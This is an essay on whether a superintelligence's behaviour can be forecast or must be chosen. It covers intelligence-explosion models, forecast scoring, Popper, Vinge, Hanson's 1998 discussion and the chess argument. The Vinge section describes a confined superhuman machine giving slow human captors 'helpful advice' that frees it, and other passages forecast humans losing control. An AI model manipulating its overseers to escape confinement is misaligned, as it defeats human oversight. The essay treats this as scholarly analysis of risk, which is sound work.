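# Predicting a superintelligence or choosing where it should go

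## The question and the distinctions it depends on

A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but people have argued since the 1950s about what would follow if somebody did. The argument involves two different questions. One is what a superintelligence will do, which is a matter of forecasting. The other is what we want it to do, which is a decision that somebody would then have to carry out.

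Engineers who launch a rocket pick a target and program a course rather than guess where it will end up. Some writers apply this comparison to superintelligence and conclude that people should start by deciding where they want to go, not by forecasting its behaviour.

Other writers hold that nobody can foresee anything useful once a machine much smarter than people exists. Weighing that claim first requires separating the senses of "foresee", because a person can know when an event will happen but not its result, or know the result but not the steps that lead to it.

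### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Definitions of superintelligence differ mostly in how high they set the bar. An early definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, adopted it in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, but concedes that "much" and "practically" are vague. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses nearly the same standard in *AI Futures Model* (2025), which requires an AI to be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has spoken of AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", which would exclude a system that fell short in even one. In CBS News's *Humans are "close to being outsmarted"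 by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the physicist Max Tegmark gave the example of an AI smarter than all eight billion people put together. He said that would certainly count, though it is a much higher bar than outdoing the best individuals.

Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* pointed out in November 2026 that there is no generally agreed technical threshold for superintelligence. Two people who expect exactly the same events can therefore give dates years apart for its arrival. The definitions also cover only ability, so they leave open what the system would be trying to achieve and whether it would be conscious.

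An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, which speeds up further progress. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965, in a passage MIRI reproduces. Suppose a machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

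Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a recent version in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less. In their account, AI systems get better and faster at AI research, which amounts to hiring more researchers, and this larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at a running cost like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

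Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For the case where AI does all the research, Chan and colleagues express the balance between this growing difficulty and the growth of the workforce as a number *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress fades over time if *r* is below 1, continues at a steady pace if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* is above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, based on limited historical data. Even with *r* above 1, the loop could be slower because experiments need computing power, some tasks may resist automation, and a single large training run can take three months or more.

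Superintelligence is a kind of system and an intelligence explosion is a process, and either could occur without the other. Steady progress might lead to superintelligence without an explosion. An explosion might also stall if *r* fell below 1 before any system had passed the best humans across the board.

### Timing, steps, end states and consequences

Much of the public argument is about dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. The milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance for 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under". Such short forecasts rely on the time horizon, which is the length of task,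 measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. Naam disputed this basis in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that OpenAI's data on its own internal work showed the horizon at 80% success growing much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. These disagreements about when a superhuman researcher will arrive do not settle what it would lead to.

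A path prediction concerns the particular steps that a system or a society will take. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, which describes a sequence of dated events. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the date with half the probability on either side) had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time of publication. The team kept 2027 in the scenario because he still thought it was the most likely year, and because changing the text would have been annoying.

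Detailed scenarios are hard to get right on any subject because every step has to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the whole scenario comes true is about 11% (0.8^10). So even the most likely single scenario can be very unlikely.

An outcome prediction specifies an end state but not the steps leading to it. For example, a novice can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without foreseeing its moves. This example comes from *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Tegmark made the same kind of prediction when he warned CBS News that, if the world allows an unfettered race to build superintelligent robots, the probability that humans lose control within a few decades is "way above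 50%". Whether or not his estimate is justified, he gives an end state and a loose deadline without describing how humans would lose control.

An end state can be foreseeable when its date is not. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to see that nuclear chain reactions were possible. He warned the United States government about atomic weapons in 1939, but he could not have predicted that the first one would be ready to test in six years. Elections are the reverse, since American law fixes the date of the next presidential election but nobody knows who will win it.

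Near-term developments can also be easier to predict than their consequences. Chan and colleagues expect, with some confidence, that AI will take over much more of AI research within a few years. They are far less sure about the consequences, and the possibilities they list range from medical cures arriving decades early to human extinction.

The remaining question is what would follow from a given action. Aguirre (2016), in *Predicting the Future (of Life)*, observes that almost every decision contains a prediction of this kind for each option, and that people can say with great confidence what will happen if someone jumps off a bridge. They can say this even when they have no idea whether anyone will jump. So a person may be unable to forecast the course of events and still know a good deal about how a particular choice would change it. A person may also be able to forecast events fairly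 well without knowing what effect a particular law or treaty would have.

### Baseline forecasts, conditional forecasts and goals

Lifland and colleagues give their 2027 date "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That makes it a baseline forecast, which predicts what will happen if nobody acts to change course. A conditional forecast assumes that somebody takes a stated action. Mowshowitz gives a simple example when he writes that the dates move later if AI companies or governments limit the pace of development or pause it.

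The difference matters when the forecast date arrives. Suppose the 2027 forecast alarms governments into imposing a pause, and no superhuman researcher appears. The forecast assumed there would be no pause, so this outcome would neither refute nor confirm it, even though the warning succeeded.

Conditions can also include facts that nobody chooses. Chan and colleagues calculate that if companies fully automate AI research, *r* then stays at its estimated level and no other bottleneck appears, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. Companies can decide to attempt full automation, but they will have to discover the value of *r*. A reader can accept the arithmetic and still doubt either condition, and the calculation doesn't estimate the probability of either.

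Goals are easy to mistake for forecasts, because both come with dates. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI aims to develop a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI would be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Whether those extrapolations prove accurate is a separate question from whether OpenAI meets its target, even though the year is the same. One can also object to the target because reaching it would be bad, but that objection has no bearing on the extrapolations.

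Yudkowsky and Soares tie this difference to a result in decision theory in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says, roughly, that anything which pursues some outcomes over others without waste behaves as if it had two separate ingredients: a set of probabilities, and a utility function that records how much it values each outcome. In the usual notation, the value of an action *a* is

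V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. The term P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, which is a conditional forecast. The term U(*o*) is where the destination enters. Experience can correct the probabilities. It cannot correct the utilities in the same way, and so, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, two minds that predict very well will tend to agree, while two that steer very well may head for opposite places, like skilled generals on the two sides of a war.

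Two people might agree that a pause in AI development would delay new medicines by five years and cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%, and still disagree about whether to pause. Better forecasting would not resolve their disagreement. Two others might want exactly the same future but disagree about pausing because one of them thinks it would leave the chance of a catastrophe at 10%.

### How to score a forecast

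Someone who says that an event is 70% likely has not made a mistake if it doesn't happen. It takes many forecasts to check whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A speaker in a discussion published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, describes a poorly calibrated forecaster, who calls many things 99% likely when a number of them then don't happen.

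Calibration alone is a weak test, because a useless forecaster can pass it. The same speaker notes that a forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is well calibrated if about half of the events happen.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, tests for more. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 0.8 for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.

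| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Permanent fence-sitting earns 0.25, which makes that figure a handy mark to beat. (Some tournaments also add the squared gap for the "no" answer, which doubles every number.)

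Suppose that seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave all ten a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated and has an average squared error of 0.21. A forecaster who gave 0.9 to the seven that happened and 0.1 to the three that did not is a little too cautious, and so less well calibrated, but has an average squared error of 0.01 because they could tell the two groups of events apart.

Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the obvious alternative, rewarding a forecaster by the probability given to whatever turns out true, encourages exaggeration. A forecaster who believes that something is 80% likely and says so can expect a reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while claiming 100% brings an expected 0.8. (They print 0.64 for the first figure, which leaves out the second product.) Under the Brier score, where lower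 is better, a forecaster who believes *q* and states *p* can expect a score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The same forecaster can expect 0.16 for stating 80% and 0.20 for claiming certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a score based on the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, which also rewards honesty and gives the same total whether one treats the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or as two.

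Forecasts about superintelligence are hard to score this way, partly because one result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose one person gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a 60% chance and another gives it 45%. If it arrives, they score 0.16 and about 0.30; if it does not, they score 0.36 and about 0.20. One of them will look better in either case, though both forecasts might have been reasonable. Scoring also requires an event that people can recognise. The milestone that Lifland and colleagues use is more exact than "superintelligence", but it depends on what a company would prefer if it had to choose between its AI systems and the best human researchers in the world, and no company is likely to face that choice.

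## 1957 to 1998: the first arguments that the future cannot be predicted, and the first replies

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the future was unpredictable before anyone argued that superintelligence would make it so. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, he criticized historicism, his name for the belief that the main aim of the social sciences is to predict history. *Philosophy and Ideology* (Jordan, 1963) quotes Popper's definition and describes some Marxists who fit it. Nikolai Bukharin, for example, was confident that Marxism could make predictions about society much as natural science does about nature. But he thought Marxists could predict only the direction of social processes, not their timing, because nobody knew how fast they moved.

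### Popper's argument

In his preface, Popper conceded that the body of the book had shown only that historicism was a poor method. He had since found that predicting the course of history was impossible "for strictly logical reasons". The core of the proof, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces, has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
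2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Antibiotics and nuclear weapons make the first premise hard to deny. The argument depends mostly on the second, as an article on Mises Wire points out. The simplest case for the second premise is that predicting the content of a discovery amounts to making it. For example, a physicist who predicted the equations of general relativity in 1900 would have discovered the theory fifteen years early.

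Popper also sketched a more formal version. A scientist or a calculating machine can work out its own future results only by doing the work that produces them, and by then it is too late for a prediction. He extended this to societies of predictors working together. The argument covers only a society that forecasts itself, so it would not rule out prediction by an outside observer who already knew more.

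Popper's first premise is that knowledge strongly influences history, not that it determines everything, so he claimed to have refuted prediction only to the extent that new knowledge may affect the events in question. His proof does not rule out conditional predictions, which are predictions that something will happen under stated conditions. Elsewhere in the book he distinguished prophecies, such as a forecast that a typhoon is coming, from technological predictions, such as a forecast that a shelter needs concrete buttresses on its north side to withstand a typhoon. Technological predictions, which engineers depend on, are conditional.

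The second premise is also narrower than it seems, because people can sometimes predict that they will know something without predicting what they will know. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its scientists did not know the sequence of the human genome, but they planned to have it within fifteen years, and they declared the work finished in 2003. Similarly, the fact that nobody can write down the design of a superintelligence today doesn't prevent people from estimating when somebody will.

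Popper agreed that trends exist but denied that they are laws, because a trend that has lasted for centuries can end within a decade if the conditions behind it change. He also doubted that watching a process that happens only once could reveal where it leads. Someone who had watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, would have no reason to expect a butterfly. Building the first superintelligence would be such a process for the society that did it.

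Short-range forecasts and physical limits are safer from new discoveries. We can estimate how many people will be forty next year from the number who are thirty-nine now, and no discovery in the next twelve months will change that number much. New knowledge can't change the laws of nature, though it can change what people do within them and may correct our beliefs about them.

Popper's critics mostly attacked his account of the people he was refuting. *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review in *Partisan Review*, argued that he had constructed "historicism" selectively so that he could link it to totalitarianism. The article on Mises Wire considers the objection that Marx described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. If that is right, Popper misclassified Marx, but his proof is unaffected. The proof also applies to Bukharin's fallback position that we can predict the direction of events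 but not their timing, because a discovery can change their direction as well as their speed.

### Inventing a future instead of predicting it

One response to Popper's conclusion is to ask what people want to happen instead of what will happen. Dennis Gabor, the physicist who invented holography, did this in *Inventing the Future* (1963). He agreed that rational thought could not predict the future, even with the help of computers. Forecasters could at best map the possibilities visible at the time, and new inventions would keep adding to them. But, he wrote, "futures can be invented". He worried mainly about nuclear war, overpopulation and an age of leisure for which people were unprepared, and he thought society needed to direct inventive effort at such problems.

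Erich Jantsch turned this contrast into a classification in *Technological Forecasting in Perspective* (1967), a survey for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Exploratory forecasting starts from present knowledge and projects where it may lead. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's lists of expected innovations, published the same year, are a well-known example. Normative forecasting starts from future goals or needs and works back to the present.

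A normative forecaster might use a relevance tree, with an objective at the top that branches into missions, then into the systems each mission requires, and then into the technical problems that stand in the way. The forecaster gives every branch a weight and multiplies down the tree. If a mission counts for 0.4 of the objective and a system for 0.5 of that mission, the system counts for 0.2 of the whole. The weights measure importance to the objective, not probability, so events cannot prove them wrong as they can a prediction. Jantsch thought forecasting worked best when normative and exploratory forecasting repeatedly informed each other, so that people revised their goals as they learned what was possible.

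John Robinson gave the backward-looking approach its name, backcasting, in *Energy Backcasting* (1982). Energy planners had been extrapolating demand and then building power stations to meet it, which helps to make the forecast come true. Robinson proposed to begin with the energy system people wanted and to work out whether and how they could get there. His method had six steps:

1. Specify the goals and constraints.
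2. Describe current energy production and consumption.
3. Outline the future economy.
4. Estimate how much energy that economy would need.
5. Find a mix of supplies that would meet the need.
6. Determine the implications, including the policies it would take and their social and environmental effects.

This procedure needs no baseline forecast of how much energy people will use if policy stays the same. It still relies on conditional forecasts, most obviously in the fourth step. Robinson could make those because energy analysts knew roughly how much fuel a steel mill or a heated house requires. Gabor, Jantsch and Robinson all assumed that people would continue to do the inventing and planning, whereas the argument about superintelligence starts without that assumption.

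### Good's machine and its proviso

The word "singularity" entered the discussion in 1958, the year after Popper's book, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann. They had discussed how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue". Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technological progress, and Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, reads the remark the same way.

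In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the war, described a machine smarter than people, which he called an "ultraintelligent machine". He argued that it would set off an intelligence explosion and concluded that it would be the last invention people need ever make. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that alone does not count against his argument for an intelligence explosion.

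Good made his claim about the last invention conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes the condition, but Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, leaves it out and puts a full stop after "ever make", which changes the meaning a good deal. With the condition, Good is predicting only what happens if the machine cooperates, not how likely it is to cooperate. The condition is also awkward because people would be relying on the machine to explain how to control it, so it would already have to be cooperative enough to answer honestly.

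Good's argument also falls short of showing that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, as he claimed. If a machine outdoes people at every intellectual task, it will outdo them at designing machines, but the argument doesn't establish how much better the next machine would be or how long it would take to build. Still, Popper's proof does not clearly rule out Good's kind of prediction, because Good said that human intelligence would fall far behind but did not claim to know anything that the machines would discover.

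### Vinge's wall

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer. In March 1993 he told a symposium sponsored by NASA that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biological improvements to the human brain.

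His argument that this event would be a break with the past starts from the speed of problem-solving. Animals adapt to problems about as fast as natural selection can work, because each solution has to be tested in the real world. People can test solutions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations much faster still would make the world as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He therefore called the event a point where "our old models must be discarded". As evidence he cited his fellow science fiction writers, who could once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead but now felt "an opaque wall across the future" much nearer. He admitted that he could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the event.

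Speed alone would not make a mind incomprehensible, and Vinge did not claim it would. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight, and a human mind running a million times faster would still be a human mind. Vinge called such a fast human mind "weak superhumanity" and thought the real break would come from minds that were deeper as well as faster. His argument that the future cannot be predicted therefore depends on minds about which he could say very little, and it rests almost entirely on the comparison with animals.

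The strong claim here is that nobody can foresee anything about the world after smarter minds begin to act. A milder claim is that this world would be harder to understand than earlier periods of change, so that much of the detail is lost. Vinge's comparison supports the milder claim fairly well, but his essay is difficult to square with the strong one because he went on to make predictions. He argued, for instance, that confining a superhuman machine would fail. If you were locked in a house by people who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He predicted this outcome without being able to say what the advice would be.

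Vinge also thought that nobody could prevent the event, because any country that banned such machines would lose out to one that didn't. But he believed that people could influence how it went. "We have the freedom to establish initial conditions", he wrote, and some conditions would lead to less hostile results than others. He compared the situation to an avalanche, which a small push can start, and conceded that people might not know which push was right. His recommendation to steer makes sense only if people can know something, however rough, about how different beginnings affect what comes later, which would be impossible if the strong claim were true.

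### The 1998 discussion

The economist Robin Hanson led the first organised examination of these claims. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open discussion followed on an email list from 6 to 20 September. Vinge was used to people doubting that a machine with human-level intelligence could be built. He was surprised that this group mostly accepted that one could be built and objected instead to the idea that its successors would be unknowable. Eight of the comments later appeared in a book chapter of the same title (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

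Nick Bostrom's contribution, "Singularity and Predictability", examined the logic most closely. He found that people used the word "singularity" for three separate claims, which he called Verticality (progress becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He pointed out that the first two could be true and the third false. Treating unpredictability as part of the definition made it seem settled before anyone had argued for it. A year earlier, in *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) had noticed another oddity of this definition. If the singularity is the point past which prediction is meaningless, it would not occur for anyone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction, even if every other part of it happened.

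Bostrom also drew out what the strong claim implies. It says that we cannot know what the world will be like after superintelligence, not just that we know little about it now. Anyone who accepted it would have no reason to try to make things go well, because they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. This doesn't show that the claim is false, but it means that a person cannot accept it and also urge one policy over another for its long-run results. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) returned to the point that beliefs about the far future influence private and public decisions whether or not people examine them.

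He then predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if there were several competing agents, economic reasoning would describe part of their behaviour. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, added firmer limits from physics. Relativity very probably rules out signals faster than light. Physicists had also proved in 1982, using only facts available since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and a future mind would face that limit too. Nielsen reasoned that calling an event predictable means only that we do not give every possibility the same probability, and by that standard a world run by AI would not be wholly unpredictable.

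These predictions counter the strong claim, but they are not equally useful. The speed of light limits how fast a superintelligence could spread, but it doesn't determine whether any people would be alive to see it. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about social and political institutions.

Bostrom had a bolder proposal for answering those questions, which was to predict the outcome by finding out what the creators of the first superintelligence will want. He reasoned that because people will create it, they should be able to influence its values, and its technology would then let it arrange the world to suit those values. In *Re: After the Singularity*, Bostrom (1997) had already suggested that the deeper desires of influential people in the society that first built a superintelligence would determine the later course of events. By 1998 he called this the track hypothesis. It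 holds that each plausible set of values defines an end state, and that once events are on the track to one end state, they continue until they reach it.

The proposal turns a forecast into a question about the choice of destination, but it still requires some forecasting. Bostrom assumed, without giving a probability, that the builders would not make a serious mistake and give the machine values they did not intend. He also admitted that someone who knew the values might still be unable to work out what they implied. For example, a person told that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure would not know what arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, or what it would feel like to live there.

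Eliezer Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view of goals in the same discussion. He thought it a very bad idea to impose a goal on an AI, because the symbols that make up the goal could take on other meanings. An instruction to serve humans would not protect them if "serve" came to mean "exterminate". He also argued that superintelligences would be better placed than people to work out what was good and act on it. If so, people needn't choose a destination at all. Bostrom rejected the assumption behind this second argument. He argued that a mind does not adopt worthy aims merely by becoming intelligent, and that a superintelligence could logically want to turn the universe into park benches. If Bostrom was right, leaving the machine to find the destination is itself a reckless choice. Yudkowsky later gave up his 1998 position.

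Vinge had compared the gap between superintelligences and humans to the gap between humans and goldfish, and Hanson focused on this comparison. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot handle abstract ideas. Humans can, and they have learned a good deal about minds in general, so the two gaps may not be alike. Groups of people also understand things that no individual does. Hanson expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point beyond which we can foresee nothing.

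Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the email discussion, argued that even the comparison with simple animals proves less than people think. A butterfly has no idea what a human being is, but it flies away from large animals, and that is a sensible policy towards people with nets. Its crude model of humans works at the level of detail the butterfly needs. By the same reasoning, people might predict a few important things about a superintelligence while missing nearly everything about its thoughts. (The example is less comforting than it sounds, since people with nets still catch butterflies.)

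In *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson (1998) had also asked why prediction should fail at a particular date. He argued that prediction gets harder the further ahead one looks, whatever date one starts from, so a barrier at one particular time needs its own argument. It is fair to ask Vinge for that argument, although distance doesn't always make prediction harder. An actuary can be much surer that a man of eighty will be dead in fifty years than in five.

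Other objections concerned how sudden the change would be. Hanson noted that people tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain in intelligence may be harder to find than the last. For example, computers had made engineers far more capable over several decades without making chips improve any faster. The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because he thought even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower organisations.

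Recent mathematical work gives some support to those who doubted a vertical rise. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time taken by each round of self-improvement falls rapidly towards zero. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2. But if no round can take less than a month, two years can hold at most 24. Growth may still be faster than exponential in that case, which would be enough to make most forecasts wrong. Vinge had borrowed the word "singularity" for a place where a simple, smooth model stops working and a more complicated one has to replace it, and had never meant that anything would become infinite.

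In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points, that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that later progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He called this the mild form of his claim and still found it very credible. He leaned intuitively towards the strong version but had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He had even become more open to the idea that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be fairly human, with vastly better unconscious processing behind it, much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

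He also considered what signs might precede the singularity. If engineers kept writing large systems line by line, he would bet that the systems' complexity would stall progress. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems in biological terms. Engineers began using trained neural networks on a large scale in about 2012, at the late end of that range. The mild claim allows forecasts like this one.

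In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) wrote that he was now mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". How soon the change would come and how fast it would go remained in dispute. In a message that Hanson (1998) forwarded as *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*, Vinge also conceded that someone who became more than human would see the event as a horizon, which moves as the observer moves. He still preferred the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human.

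### Three meanings of one word

The strong claim persisted after the retreat in 1998, partly because people kept using "singularity" to mean different things. In 2009 Sandberg counted nine meanings, including the steepest point of an economic growth curve, after which progress would slow down. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on the risks of AI, AI alignment researchers have largely dropped the term.

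Yudkowsky sorted the main uses of the word "singularity" into three schools in a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He gave each school a core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely |
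| Event Horizon | Smarter minds will make the future different in kind and stranger than most science fiction | The future after such minds exist is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion | Minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, and progress surges to superintelligence |

Vinge's view is the Event Horizon, which Yudkowsky regarded as the original meaning of "Singularity". Its core claim is close to the mild form that Vinge defended in 1998. It also allows some predictions. For example, Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* says that one can expect profound changes without knowing what superintelligent beings will think of or intend.

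The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Extending the historical trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim that nothing after that arrival can be foreseen. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because it assumes that progress will keep its old pace once machines are doing the research. People often combine the Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion schools, but their strong claims conflict too. The claim that a feedback loop will carry AI far past human ability until it meets physical limits is a prediction about what happens after smarter minds exist, which the strong Event Horizon claim rules out.

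## 2006 to 2019: foreseeing the outcome without foreseeing the steps

In 2006, a year before he described the three schools, Yudkowsky drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in 2008 in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In it, he replied to the claim that minds smarter than ours are wholly unpredictable, using the example of a chess player facing a stronger opponent. Yudkowsky argued that the player could predict the opponent's moves only if he were at least as good at chess, but that to predict who will win, he needs to know only what the opponent is aiming for and that the opponent is good at achieving it.

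Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in 2025 on the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, using the chess program Stockfish 17 as the stronger player. They extended it to AIs that act in the real world, writing that as such an AI gets smarter, its exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach whatever it was steering towards.

### The chess argument in numbers

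Chess federations rate players with the Elo system, which turns a difference in ratings into an expected score. A player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's can expect to score

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Because draws count, that could mean 99 wins and a loss in a hundred games, or 98 wins and two draws.

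If the weaker player has an even chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves, the chance of guessing 40 in a row is (1/2)^40, or about one in a trillion. Even with a 90% chance of guessing each move, the chance of getting all 40 right is only about 1.5%.

Some of this contrast arises because a game has three possible results but a vast number of possible move sequences, so the result is easier to guess even when the players are equal. The effect of a growing skill gap is more informative. The stronger player's expected score rises from 0.50 with no rating lead to 0.76 with a lead of 200 points, 0.91 with 400 and 0.99 with 800, while the weaker player gets no better at predicting the moves.

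Foreseeing the result of a chess game without foreseeing the moves can seem paradoxical, since the moves determine the result. In a 2008 post, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compared the world champion Garry Kasparov with an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player who tries to predict either one's move can only look for the best move, and so will make the same guess for both. The belief that Kasparov is better makes a difference only when the weak player predicts who would win if the two played each other.

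*Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the puzzle with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. You assign a probability to each move that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, might make. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using your probabilities. You have the same expectations about each program's next move, but you would much rather play against RandomBlue.

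A simplified case resolves the puzzle. Every position has 20 legal moves, only one is sound, and you can't tell which. You give each move a 5% chance, which is well calibrated for both programs. But Deep Blue finds the sound move every time, while RandomBlue finds it one time in twenty and has about one chance in ten trillion of finding it ten times in a row. You know that Deep Blue's choices depend on facts about the position that you can't work out, but your probabilities for single moves don't reflect this. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a surprising move from a stronger player is therefore evidence that the position is better for that player than you thought.

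### What the argument takes for granted

The forecast works only if the goal is known, a condition Yudkowsky mentioned in a parenthesis. Suppose an engine with an 800-point lead may be trying to win or to lose. If it is trying to lose, it will score close to 0. Someone who thinks the two aims equally likely should expect it to score about a half, the same as for two players of equal strength, so knowing the engine's skill no longer helps them predict the result.

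Skill also has to be able to decide the result. *What is Vinge's principle?* limits the unpredictability of smarter agents to "rich" domains, which are too complicated for the less intelligent party to make perfect decisions. Tic-tac-toe is not rich for most adults, who can force a draw against any opponent, including a superintelligence. In chess, a player with only a king will lose to a competent opponent with a king and queen, however skilled the player is. The real world is surely rich, but a superintelligence's starting resources would depend partly on what people give it.

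Practice can sometimes make up for a lack of skill. If a chess engine always answers the same position with the same move, a weaker player could in principle find a winning line by trial and error and then repeat it. People might rehearse against copies of an AI in the same way, if the copies behaved like the original and could not tell a rehearsal from the real event.

Chess also limits what a program can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. A system that acts in the world isn't limited in this way. There is also no record of contests between superintelligences and people from which to calculate a rating, so the figure of 0.99 can't be applied to them. At most, the argument supports a conditional forecast that a superintelligence with a known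 goal and enough resources will probably achieve that goal.

### Predicting from the designers or from a human template

A forecaster who can't look up a superintelligence's goal needs another way to find it, or a forecast that doesn't require it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, described three approaches. He started from a claim he had argued for in 1998, that a highly intelligent mind could want almost anything. He now called this the orthogonality thesis, and he denied that it makes a superintelligence's behaviour impossible to predict.

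The first approach relies on the designers' competence. It is close to Bostrom's 1998 proposal to predict the outcome from what the builders want, but it explicitly requires that they succeed in giving the system a stable goal.

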